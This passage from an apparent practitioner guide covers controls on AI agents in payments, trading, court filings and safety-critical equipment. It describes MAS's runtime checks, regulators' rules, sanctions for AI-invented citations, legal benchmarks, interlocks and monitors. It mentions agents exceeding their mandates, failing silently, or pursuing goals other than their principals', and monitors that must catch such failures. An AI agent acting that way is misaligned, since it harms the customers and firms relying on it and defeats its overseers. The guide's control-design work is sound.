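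Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while a language model usually needs seconds to choose an action. An agent that places each order itself is therefore safer in one respect, because it trades much more slowly. But if the agent can start or configure a fast trading program, one wrong instruction is enough to send bad orders at that program's speed. The limit should therefore be in the program that sends the orders, so that it applies regardless of who gave the instruction.

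### When many firms' agents act alike

A firm can follow all five steps and still contribute to a market crash. Suppose 20 funds each let an agent sell up to €50 million of shares a day, which is a sensible limit for each fund. If all the agents react to the same news in the same way, they sell €1 billion within minutes and the price collapses, even though every agent stayed within its limit.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, examined this possibility in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that agents responding to similar information, or interacting across institutions, could amplify volatility and cash shortages. This risk resembles the common-cause failures of redundant checks, except that the similar models belong to different companies.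 None of these companies can measure the overlap, because only a supervisor or an exchange can see enough of the market.

Agents may also move money faster in normal times. In *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, Tan (2026) reports a similar concern from Chia Der Jiun, managing director of MAS, Singapore's central bank. He expects customers' agents to shift funds "for smaller differences in benefits and incentives", which could make it harder for banks to plan how much cash and collateral they need. Both warnings are reasonable extrapolations rather than findings from measured events, and few agents yet have the authority to cause such a problem.

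### Singapore's checks before an action

Knight's limits failed because they were not between the decision and the market. On 3 July 2026, MAS, together with financial institutions and technology companies, published a design for checks at this point, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

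*MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes four components that share a single structured record, called the "governance envelope", of what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for the decision.

1. Agent identity. The system matches the proposed action to a registered agent and verifies the agent against its entry in the registry. No other evaluation starts before this.
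2. Controls repository. This is the institution's rulebook. It contains controls drawn from company policies, regulation, product rules and the customer's own mandate.
3. Disposition engine. It evaluates the action against the relevant controls and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
4. Audit log. It records every decision the system makes about an action. New entries can be added but old ones can't be changed without leaving a trace.

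Suppose the payment agent wants to pay an invoice of €12,400 to a supplier whose bank account changed 30 days ago. The envelope lists the supplier, account, amount, invoice number and reason for the payment, and refers to the order and the delivery record. The identity check confirms that the request comes from the registered payment agent and that the agent's entry allows it to release payments. The engine retrieves the company's rules. The invoice number is new and the daily total is below the cap, but the payment exceeds €10,000 and the account has changed in the past 60 days. Either condition requires a person's approval, so the engine escalates the payment. A clerk phones the supplier on an old number, confirms the account and approves the payment. The log records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, and how the company reached its decision.

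The engine would execute a €2,400 payment to a long-standing supplier automatically and deny a second payment of the same invoice. The name of the fourth outcome, "observe", suggests that the system records and watches the action without stopping it.

This design combines several safeguards from the earlier steps. It makes the check independent of the agent and gives auditors a record they can trust more than the agent's own explanation. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes the framework as a shift from overseeing a model to controlling an agent at the moment it acts. This is the right emphasis for payments because the company can change its own rules in an hour but can't change the model.

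A firm has to fill some gaps in the checks itself. The checks examine only proposed actions, so they can't catch an invoice that the agent misses or detect that the agent has silently stopped. The firm therefore still needs the comparison with an independent list of debts. The evidence in the envelope may also be wrong, for example if the supplier file already contains a forged account number.

The framework would have stopped Knight only if the rulebook had contained a rule on the total position, or one that compared the orders sent with the customer orders received. The router was a genuine, registered system, and each of its orders looked ordinary, so an engine that checked them one at a time would have executed them all.

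### The industry cases and the next phase

According to Rajah & Tann Asia, firms have applied the framework to three kinds of work. In payments and treasury operations, which manage a company's cash, agents execute routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and produce structured assessments. In client engagement, they generate insights about clients and draft material for staff. Only the payments case clearly involves moving money. The cases show that firms can fit the checks into real processes, but the summary gives no error rates, so it is unclear how many errors the checks catch.

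Tan reports that MAS has released an open-source version of the checks through the Future of Finance Institute, so other firms can now try them.

The first phase was mostly about how an institution controls agents within its own processes. MAS announced on 19 November 2026 that the next phase would cover agents from outside the institution. In a speech reported in The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, Chia said that some users were giving agents the logins to their financial accounts, and advised against it. A bank that receives such a login can't tell whether a person or an agent is using it. MAS will therefore help develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, a common way for banks to identify the agents they deal with.

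According to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, the protocol would tell the bank whom the agent represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate secure channel. The payment company could more easily have the bank enforce the agent's limits, because the bank would know which instructions came from the agent. Reliability will be the hardest item to report, because a test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that was tested.

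MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled environment for trials, with the Future of Finance Institute. In one trial, banks could let a company's agent monitor the company's cash and upcoming payments and decide when and where to move funds. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. In the other trial, customers' agents would pay with digital money, such as bank deposits recorded as tokens, after the bank had verified their identity and authority.

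Chia also asked who bears responsibility if an agent makes a wrong transaction or exceeds its instructions. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, had partly answered this a day earlier. The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* reports him saying that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf. This makes a company accountable when its own agent pays the wrong supplier, but it doesn't settle how the company and its bank should share a loss if the agent broke its mandate and the bank failed to notice.

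### Which rules bind

News reports often describe guidance, proposals and law in the same terms, so a firm has to check the status of each text. SAFR's status is the easiest to misread because a regulator published it. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

MAS's guidelines on AI risk management carry more weight. A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. MAS issued the AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on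 the firm's capabilities take effect on 7 October 2028. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, so firms got an extra year for the more technical parts.

The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary, and US banks have even less guidance on AI agents. US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version. A bank's general duty to operate safely still applies when it uses an agent, and the bank can still use the guidance's methods to test the agent and review it independently.

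Most of the binding rules don't mention agents. The SEC penalised Knight under the market access rule, which applies to any orders a broker sends, whether or not AI is involved. The rule requires a yearly review and automatic limits on total exposure, and the chief executive has to certify that the controls comply. In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

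The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. They must identify their critical or important functions, test the systems that support those functions, report major incidents, and have a plan for leaving any technology supplier on which such a function depends. DORA therefore applies to an agent that processes a bank's customer payments as it would to any other software. British firms must keep disruption to important services within their impact tolerances, whether or not an agent caused it.

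| Text | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SAFR | Industry proposal | Published July 2026 |
| Financial Stability Board's practices | Voluntary | Final version October 2026 |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations | Take effect October 2027 and October 2028 |
| US model-risk guidance | Guidance that leaves out agents | Revised April 2026 |
| US market access rule | Binding | Adopted November 2010 |
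| DORA | Binding | Applies since January 2025 |
| British impact tolerances | Binding | Fully in force since March 2025 |

Supervisors are also explaining how existing duties apply to AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and know how much they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It also wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports would be especially useful for agents, because they can show other firms which failures to test for.

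These rules bind the payment company's bank but don't directly bind the company, because it is not a financial firm. The company can ask the bank which limits it will enforce on an agent's instructions and how fast it can block the agent.

### How widely financial firms use agents

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in British finance in October 2026. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Many of the deployed agents would therefore not be able to release a payment. These figures describe only the firms that answered.

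Firms are especially cautious about letting agents make payments and trades. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

Two surveys from Hong Kong show how much the sample affects such figures. The city's securities regulator questioned 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% of them (six groups) used agents in their operations and another 25% (five groups) were running pilots. The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research commissioned a broader study between January and July. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that 13% of financial institutions in that study used agents and 56% planned to. The British and Hong Kong surveys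 covered different kinds of firm and may have counted different systems as agents, so the higher British figure doesn't show that British firms are far ahead.

In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, and 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for such systems. These assurances can't replace tests on the firm's own cases. Lewis Silkin adds that the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of these supply relationships, and that only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a cloud supplier. A fault at one large provider could therefore affect many firms at once, and most would be trying their fallback for the first time.

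### Whether agents need rules of their own

Many financial firms would prefer supervisors to apply the rules they already have. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants in its late 2025 discussions with banks and insurers saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They supported rules that set principles and outcomes and let firms choose the method, and several praised the Bank's existing policy on model risk. Participants also complained that differences between countries' rules raise costs and stop firms from using the same system across borders. JPMorganChase's response to the Financial Stability Board fits this view, since the practices it lists for agents resemble controls that banks already apply to staff and software.

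Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a more general argument in November. The Legal 500 reports that he compared AI agents with human representatives, who have always been able to pursue goals other than their principals'. He stressed governance, transparency and compliance with current rules, and didn't call for new regulation. Knight's case partly supports him, because the firm broke a rule that was already in force, and complying with it would have prevented most of the loss.

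But some of the same firms said in the Bank of England's discussions that traditional validation, which tries to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. They also questioned whether a person could stay in the loop, and suggested more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. This is an argument for revising model-risk rules, though the revision doesn't need to be a separate law for agents.

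Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, expects people increasingly to delegate financial decisions to agents. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that he told the Financial Times the regulator would need greater authority to keep up. He also wanted the government to examine whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under the regulator's rules, since people use them for financial questions. Three months later, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator was not asking for new powers yet. He accepted that the scope of regulation might eventually have to change, but called this a question for society and Parliament.

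Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls to match an agent's permissions and potential impact, but doesn't require a person to approve every output or action. This lets firms choose their methods, as the industry prefers, while still addressing the permissions that distinguish an agent from a model that only gives advice.

The industry is right about agents that a firm runs on its own behalf. The firm bears the duty, controls the permissions and can install a checkpoint without waiting for a regulator, and a detailed rule about today's agents would soon be out of date. The industry's case is weaker for transactions between one party's agent and another party's systems. A bank can't establish on its own how a customer's agent proves its mandate, and it benefits from terms that leave the customer with the loss. Ramasamy's request for more guidance on hand-offs between agents concerns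 a similar gap. Common rules on identity, authority and liability would help, and MAS and the FCA have started work with the industry on identity and authority. Until those rules exist, a company that connects its own agent to a bank should settle in the contract who pays when the agent exceeds its mandate.

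## Applying the steps to court filings and other legal work

One wrong clause in a contract that an agent drafts can cost the company more than a misdirected payment, even though the agent has no access to a bank account. To correct the mistake, the company may also need the consent of a judge or an opponent, who may refuse.

### What makes legal work critical

Missed deadlines cause some of the worst losses. In most civil cases in the US federal courts, the losing side has 30 days to appeal, and judges can extend that time only within narrow limits. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal, but the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed within the 17 days, but the Supreme Court held that he was too late. An agent that copies a deadline from a single document can also rely on a wrong date, so someone should use the rules to calculate each deadline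 independently.

A party can also lose a right by not mentioning it. A defendant who thinks a US federal court has no authority over it must usually object in its first response or lose the objection for good. If an agent leaves the objection out, the draft still reads as complete. This is the missing action described at the start, and a lawyer finds the omission only by comparing the draft with a list of possible defences.

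Nobody can reliably undo the disclosure of confidential information. According to 600 Camp's *Two “Must Study” AI Opinions* (2026), a federal court in New York held that a client's chatbot queries about a lawsuit were not privileged, so an opponent may be able to demand them. Signatures are also hard to take back. In nearly all US states, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions, so an agent with signing credentials can commit the company.

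Duties to the court stay with the lawyer who signs a filing. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The judge found that he had abandoned duties he could not delegate. One brief contained a chatbot's sentence introducing a "more coherent version of the text". A lawyer who gives an agent the court login takes the same risk, so filing is a natural point at which to require the lawyer's approval.

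| Task | Can anyone undo an error? | Who is harmed | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research note | Yes, until someone relies on it | The lawyer, and later perhaps the client | Low |
| Contract review | Yes, until the client signs | The client | Medium |
| Signed contract | Only if the other side agrees or a court intervenes | The client and anyone who depends on the contract | High |
| Court filing | A lawyer can withdraw a false citation but may not be able to revive a lost right | The client, the opponent and the court | High |

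The filing ranks above the signed contract because a company can often pay to get out of a bad contract but can't pay to restore an appeal it missed. A faulty filing also harms people who never chose to use the agent. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a New York judge complains that invented cases waste the opponent's and the court's time and may damage the reputations of the judges named as their authors.

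A research note is in the low tier, but if a colleague copies two paragraphs of it into a brief, any errors in those paragraphs belong to the highest tier.

### What the list of invented citations can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about false material produced by AI, mostly invented citations. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587.

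Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record a warning instead of a penalty. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers. Among the 158 of those 587 entries that give a meaningful sum of money, the median is $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees.

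The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many false citations went unnoticed. Its growth is also hard to interpret. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. But Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reports that five or six new cases a day were already appearing in December 2025. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, gives a total of 1,870 for 11 August, and the database grew by 314 in the next 60 days, or about five a day. The pace has hardly changed since December. Perhaps lawyers now check more while also using AI more, or perhaps the people who report cases can't keep up.

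The entries show that a firm can't solve the problem by banning one product. Only 117 of the US lawyer entries name a tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

### The checks that lawyers skipped

In February 2026, a US federal appeals court found in *Fletcher v. Experian* that a lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief and had not verified the result (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The brief contained 21 faulty citations, according to 600 Camp. The court ordered her to pay $2,500, partly because she had not been forthcoming when it asked for an explanation.

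Another lawyer paid the same amount in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York case of April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. The lawyer said she checks case names and numbers by hand against legal databases. The judge rejected any suggestion that she had done so here, because looking up any invented case would have exposed it at once. He penalised only entirely invented citations, not typing errors or real cases whose holdings she had completely misdescribed, although he called the misdescriptions grossly misleading. Counts of invented cases therefore understate the number of citations that would mislead a reader.

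Other lawyers used another AI model as their check. In the *Flycatcher* trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client, and in October 2026 she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In Louisiana, after a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft, the lawyer told the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The filing contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. The Straits Times reports that the lawyer was fined $1,000 and required to take a course. Sugar describes a Connecticut lawyer who used three AI tools for one filing and still submitted four false quotations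 and four misrepresented holdings.

Several human reviewers can also fail together. In a December 2025 Illinois case, a partner drafted part of a brief with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer said he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, he argued that only one of 58 cited cases was false, while the opponents identified 14 citations that didn't support the point. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. The firm's policy required anyone who used AI to review its output meticulously, but nobody had to confirm that this had happened. Such a policy needs a named person for each check and a record that the person did it.

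### How often legal tools are wrong

In 2023, some sellers of legal research products claimed to have eliminated invented citations by having the model retrieve real documents before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study, tested this claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so the figures don't show how often the tools invented cases. The figures are also out of date, because the models in such products have changed several times since.

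By October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who did their research by hand. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four tools were more accurate than the lawyers and scored within four points of one another.

Models do worse on a stricter test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for which 15 practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law. Thirteen models could search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours per question. To pass, an answer had to contain every point on a list the question came with, 9.4 points on average, and its links had to lead to the authorities it claimed to cite. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned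 85% of the available points. By 5 November 2026, the best score on the live version of the test (Vals AI, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026) had risen to 55.8%. Three other models were one question behind on a set of 208, so the ranking at the top means little.

Bad sources were the only defect in 4.3% of the runs that Drozdov and colleagues studied. Far more often, an answer omitted or misstated a required statute, case or interpretation. Models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, passing 20.4% of those and 29.9% of the others. A language model graded the answers, and on a sample of 341 points it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87.4% of the time. The lawyers agreed with one another on only 83.4%, so the model's grading was about as good as a lawyer's. The study gives no score for lawyers under the same all-or-nothing rule, so it doesn't contradict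 the earlier finding that AI tools can outperform lawyers.

Longer pieces of work are harder to get completely right. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published a set of 1,251 legal tasks, such as reviewing a folder of contracts and writing a report on them. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and *Parthenon Law* (2026) gives a median of 57 criteria per task. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from May 2026, the best model passed 7.1% of the tasks in a separate, private set. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports 27.1% for the best model on 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which met 96.3% of the individual criteria. If an agent had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, it would pass about 12% of tasks. The actual pass rate is higher, probably because failures are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Some of the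 improvement since May may come from corrections to the test, because Harvey has removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy. Those criteria could have made up to 17 of the 120 private tasks impossible to pass.

These scores penalize invented facts only when a criterion covers them. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for a task if the agent's work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Under this rule, the best score is 13.1%. Gemini 4 Argon drops to 3.9%, with 3.82 material hallucinations per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 0.03 but meets fewer of the criteria. The two test runs used different judges and software, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast within the second run is large.

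A firm should choose the agent whose errors it can catch. If lawyers will check every statement against the documents, they can remove anything the agent invented, so an agent that omits little is the better choice. If nobody has time for that, an agent that rarely invents anything is safer, although someone still has to look for what it left out.

### A brief with 30 citations

None of these tests measures how often a single citation is wrong, so a firm has to estimate this from its own drafts. Suppose an agent writes a brief with 30 citations, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one error is about 26%.

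If the firm wants no more than 1 brief in 100 to contain a wrong citation, only about 1 citation in 3,000 can be wrong. Its checks must then catch about 97% of the agent's errors, slightly more than the payment company's checks had to.

Independence is a poor assumption for citation errors. If errors were independent, at a rate of 1%, a brief like the one in *Flycatcher*, with 14 invented cases out of 60, would practically never occur. If errors instead came in groups of ten, the average would still be 0.3 wrong citations per brief, but only 3 briefs in 100 would contain any, and a judge would notice each of those.

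A lawyer who checks five of a draft's 30 citations at random has an 89% chance of finding a false one if ten are false, but only a 17% chance if just one is. A spot check is therefore a good way to quickly reject a draft with many false citations, but a clean result is weak evidence that the other 25 are right.

### Checking a citation in four steps

The checks should go from cheap to expensive, because a lawyer shouldn't spend ten minutes thinking about a case that doesn't exist.

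| Question | What software can do | What a lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the name, court, date and number | Search for cases missing from the database |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Compare it with the published text | Read the sentences around it |
| Does the case support the point? | Suggest the relevant passage | Read the case and decide |
| Is it still good law? | List later decisions and amendments | Judge whether they affect this point |

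An ordinary program, not a language model, should do the first check by searching a case-law database. It has to match every detail of the citation, since an invented case may carry the number of a real one. When the program finds no match, the lawyer has to find real support for the statement that relied on the citation, or withdraw the statement too. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers removed the false citations but left the statements of law that had relied on them, and the court called this a cover-up.

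*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) shows why the second check is necessary. A lawyer cited a real case and quoted it as holding that a court's review "is limited to" the records an agency had when it made its decision. The original says "typically limited", and the rest of the sentence explains why suits under an environmental law are different. A search would have found the case but missed the misquotation. Comparing the two texts would have caught the altered wording, but only someone who read the rest of the original sentence would have seen the exception.

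The third check takes the most time and is the hardest to automate. An AI model can help by finding the passage a lawyer should read or flagging citations that look doubtful. If the firm accepts the model's approval instead of having a lawyer read the passage, it has the same arrangement that failed in *Flycatcher*. To limit automation bias, the lawyer should read the passage before seeing the agent's account of it.

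For the fourth check, lawyers have long used citators, databases that list later decisions and show which ones criticise or overrule a case. A lawyer still has to interpret any warning, because it may concern a part of the decision other than the one being cited. Agents cannot yet take over this check. The models tested by Drozdov and colleagues passed 28.7% of the time on questions that depended on whether a rule was still valid, about the same as their overall average.

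All four checks start from the citations in the brief, so they can't find an important case that the agent left out. US lawyers must also tell the court about binding decisions that directly contradict their argument if the opponent hasn't mentioned them. The best way to find missing cases is a second search by someone who has the facts and the legal question but not the agent's draft.

### What courts and professional bodies require

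In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied existing professional duties to generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, protect client information, supervise others who use AI, and review its output. According to the opinion, as quoted by Vaquill, the level of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The opinion is advisory, and states and courts set the binding rules.

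Courts allow less flexibility for filings. In *Flycatcher*, the judge relied on an earlier appeals court decision that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they cite, though she said she didn't oppose using AI for research and writing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida changed its court rules to require verification that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

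Courts in other countries have taken similar positions. In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales held in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. In Ontario, Canada, a written argument must include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied every authority is authentic, whether or not anyone used AI. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, requires authors who used generative AI for written submissions to confirm that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. They may not rely solely on an AI tool for this check, which rules out the method that failed in *Flycatcher*.

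Ontario requires a certificate for every filing, which has an advantage over rules that apply only to AI users because no one has to determine whether AI was used. In about four fifths of the US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database, the tool is listed as implied or unidentified, and a lawyer who signs a colleague's draft may not know how the colleague wrote it. But the Florida and Ontario wording covers at most the first two of the four checks, so a lawyer can sign truthfully and still cite a case that doesn't support the argument. General duties of competence and honesty have to cover the remaining checks.

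Certificates may also add little to duties that lawyers already have. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it, as Vaquill notes. Sugar counts 797 US court orders on AI in filings, so a firm that works in many courts has to look up the local requirement each time. Applying the strictest version everywhere is simpler.

### Complete or proportionate verification

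Checking everything is expensive. Suppose software handles the first two checks, and a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour needs ten minutes per citation for the rest. Checking a brief with thirty citations would then take five hours of the lawyer's time and cost $1,500. If every brief with an error led to a payment of $3,000, the median in Charlotin's US data, the payments would average about $780 per brief. A firm that looked only at such payments would conclude that checking costs more than it saves.

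That calculation leaves out the client, who may lose the case, and the opponent, who has to search for decisions that don't exist. It also assumes that a lawyer can pay to be released from the duty to the court. Part of the five hours isn't extra work, because a lawyer who does the research by hand reads the cases while choosing them. An agent can save time on searching and drafting, but a firm that also counts the reading time as saved is planning not to read the cases.

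Complete verification is the right standard for court filings because the number of citations is limited, each one can be checked, and a lawyer who finds the work too slow can cite fewer cases. The same standard applies to a letter that gives up a client's right or a contract ready for signature, where the checker compares each clause with what the client agreed to.

The same standard would be wasteful for a first research note that cites 80 cases to help a lawyer decide which argument to pursue. Software can still check at almost no cost that all 80 exist, and the lawyer can read the five or six that the conclusion depends on. For a contract review, the lawyer might read every clause on liability, termination and payment but only a sample of the rest. The sample should be larger in fields where the agent is weaker. Drozdov and colleagues found that models passed 44.2% of questions in health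 law but 14.9% in family law.

Checking a document only as much as its purpose requires becomes dangerous when that purpose changes, as when someone copies a paragraph from a note into a brief. For each citation, the firm should record which checks were completed and which lawyer read the case. That record should stay attached to the copied text, and the filing software should block submission of the brief while any citation lacks a lawyer's name. Near a deadline, the lawyer can remove an unchecked citation together with the claim that depends on it, or ask the court for more time before the deadline passes.

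## Applying the steps to safety-related work

Work is safety-related if its failure can injure people, whether the agent operates equipment or only prepares something that others act on, such as a plan, a dose or a permit to work. Safety engineers also count damage to property and the environment as harm, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). On the scores used earlier, a task that can injure someone gets a 3 for severity and nearly always a 3 for reversibility, because an overdose, unlike a false legal citation, cannot be undone. These scores put the task in the high tier.

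### How an office task becomes safety-related

Even the payment agent could contribute to a physical accident. If it sets aside an invoice from the contractor who calibrates the factory's gas detectors, the contractor might stop coming and a detector might drift. Months later, a worker could enter a room that the detector wrongly shows as clear. An agent that files a recall notice for a faulty pressure valve as a newsletter could cause a similar accident.

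Often only one person has a chance to catch an error in a document before it leads to an injury. An agent might draft the list of valves that a technician must lock shut before a colleague opens a pipe, and miss a valve because it used an old drawing. Or it might copy a child's weight from a referral letter as 70 kilograms when the letter gave 70 pounds, so that a dose calculated from the weight is 2.2 times the correct dose.

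For the impact assessment, the assessor should trace each output to anyone who works near a hazard or treats a patient, then ask what that person would check independently. A nurse who gives the dose on the screen relies on the output alone, while a technician who tests the pipe for pressure before opening it doesn't rely only on the list. The company should record the pressure test as a control and name the person responsible, because people tend to drop such tests after the list has been right for years. For the unpaid contractor, the company only needs to mark suppliers that maintain safety equipment and alert the safety manager when one misses a visit.

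### A separate function that holds the limits

When an agent controls equipment, engineers add a safety function so that safety doesn't depend on the agent being right. This is a separate, simpler device that brings the equipment to a safe state when a measured quantity passes a limit. A common form is the interlock, such as a switch that cuts the power to a heater at 180°C, whatever the main controller commands. The switch works without any information about why the temperature is rising, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they could test the agent. The interlock needs its own sensor, logic and power switch, since a shared sensor could give a wrong reading to both the agent and the interlock.

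IEC 61508 ranks safer design first, protective devices second and information for users third. A heater too weak to reach the dangerous temperature protects people even if the interlock fails, so the company should look for design changes like this first.

Cutting the power is not always safe, because some systems, such as aircraft, have to keep running. For these, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system while a simple, well-tested one stands by, and a decision module switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight controls have a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

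The decision module has to hand over to the simple controller early enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can heat a vessel by at most 3°C a minute, the module checks the temperature once a minute, and the vessel warms by another 12°C after the simple controller starts cooling it. To keep the vessel below the interlock's 180°C, the module must hand over at 165°C. If the agent could heat twice as fast and the vessel still warmed by 12°C afterwards, the module would have to hand over at 162°C.

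The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the ISO/IEC report in full, describes a mathematical version of this reasoning. Engineers calculate a set of states within which the non-AI controller can keep the process safe, assuming a limit on the worst command. The report also warns that overly tight limits make an AI component behave like the limiter, so the company gains nothing from using AI.

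A monitor can instead watch the AI component for signs of failure. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for cars, where a separate monitor would detect failures that come without warning and trigger the safe state. This is useful when no single sensor can measure the danger, but the monitor is harder to get right than a temperature switch because it has to recognise a fault. If the monitor also uses AI, its designers have to show that it doesn't fail on the same inputs.

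Language-model agents usually run on a provider's servers, so the interlock and the simple controller must be on site and keep working when the connection drops. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that existing safety standards were not written for control through the cloud. Certifying the handover from cloud to local control remains unsolved.

### An interlock for 1,000 process changes

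Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a year to the settings of a chemical process, and 1 in 2,000 is unsafe. If every proposal takes effect, the interlock has to act once every two years on average. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The company decides it can tolerate one accident in 1,000 years. These figures are illustrative.

Tolerable chance of failure per demand = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year

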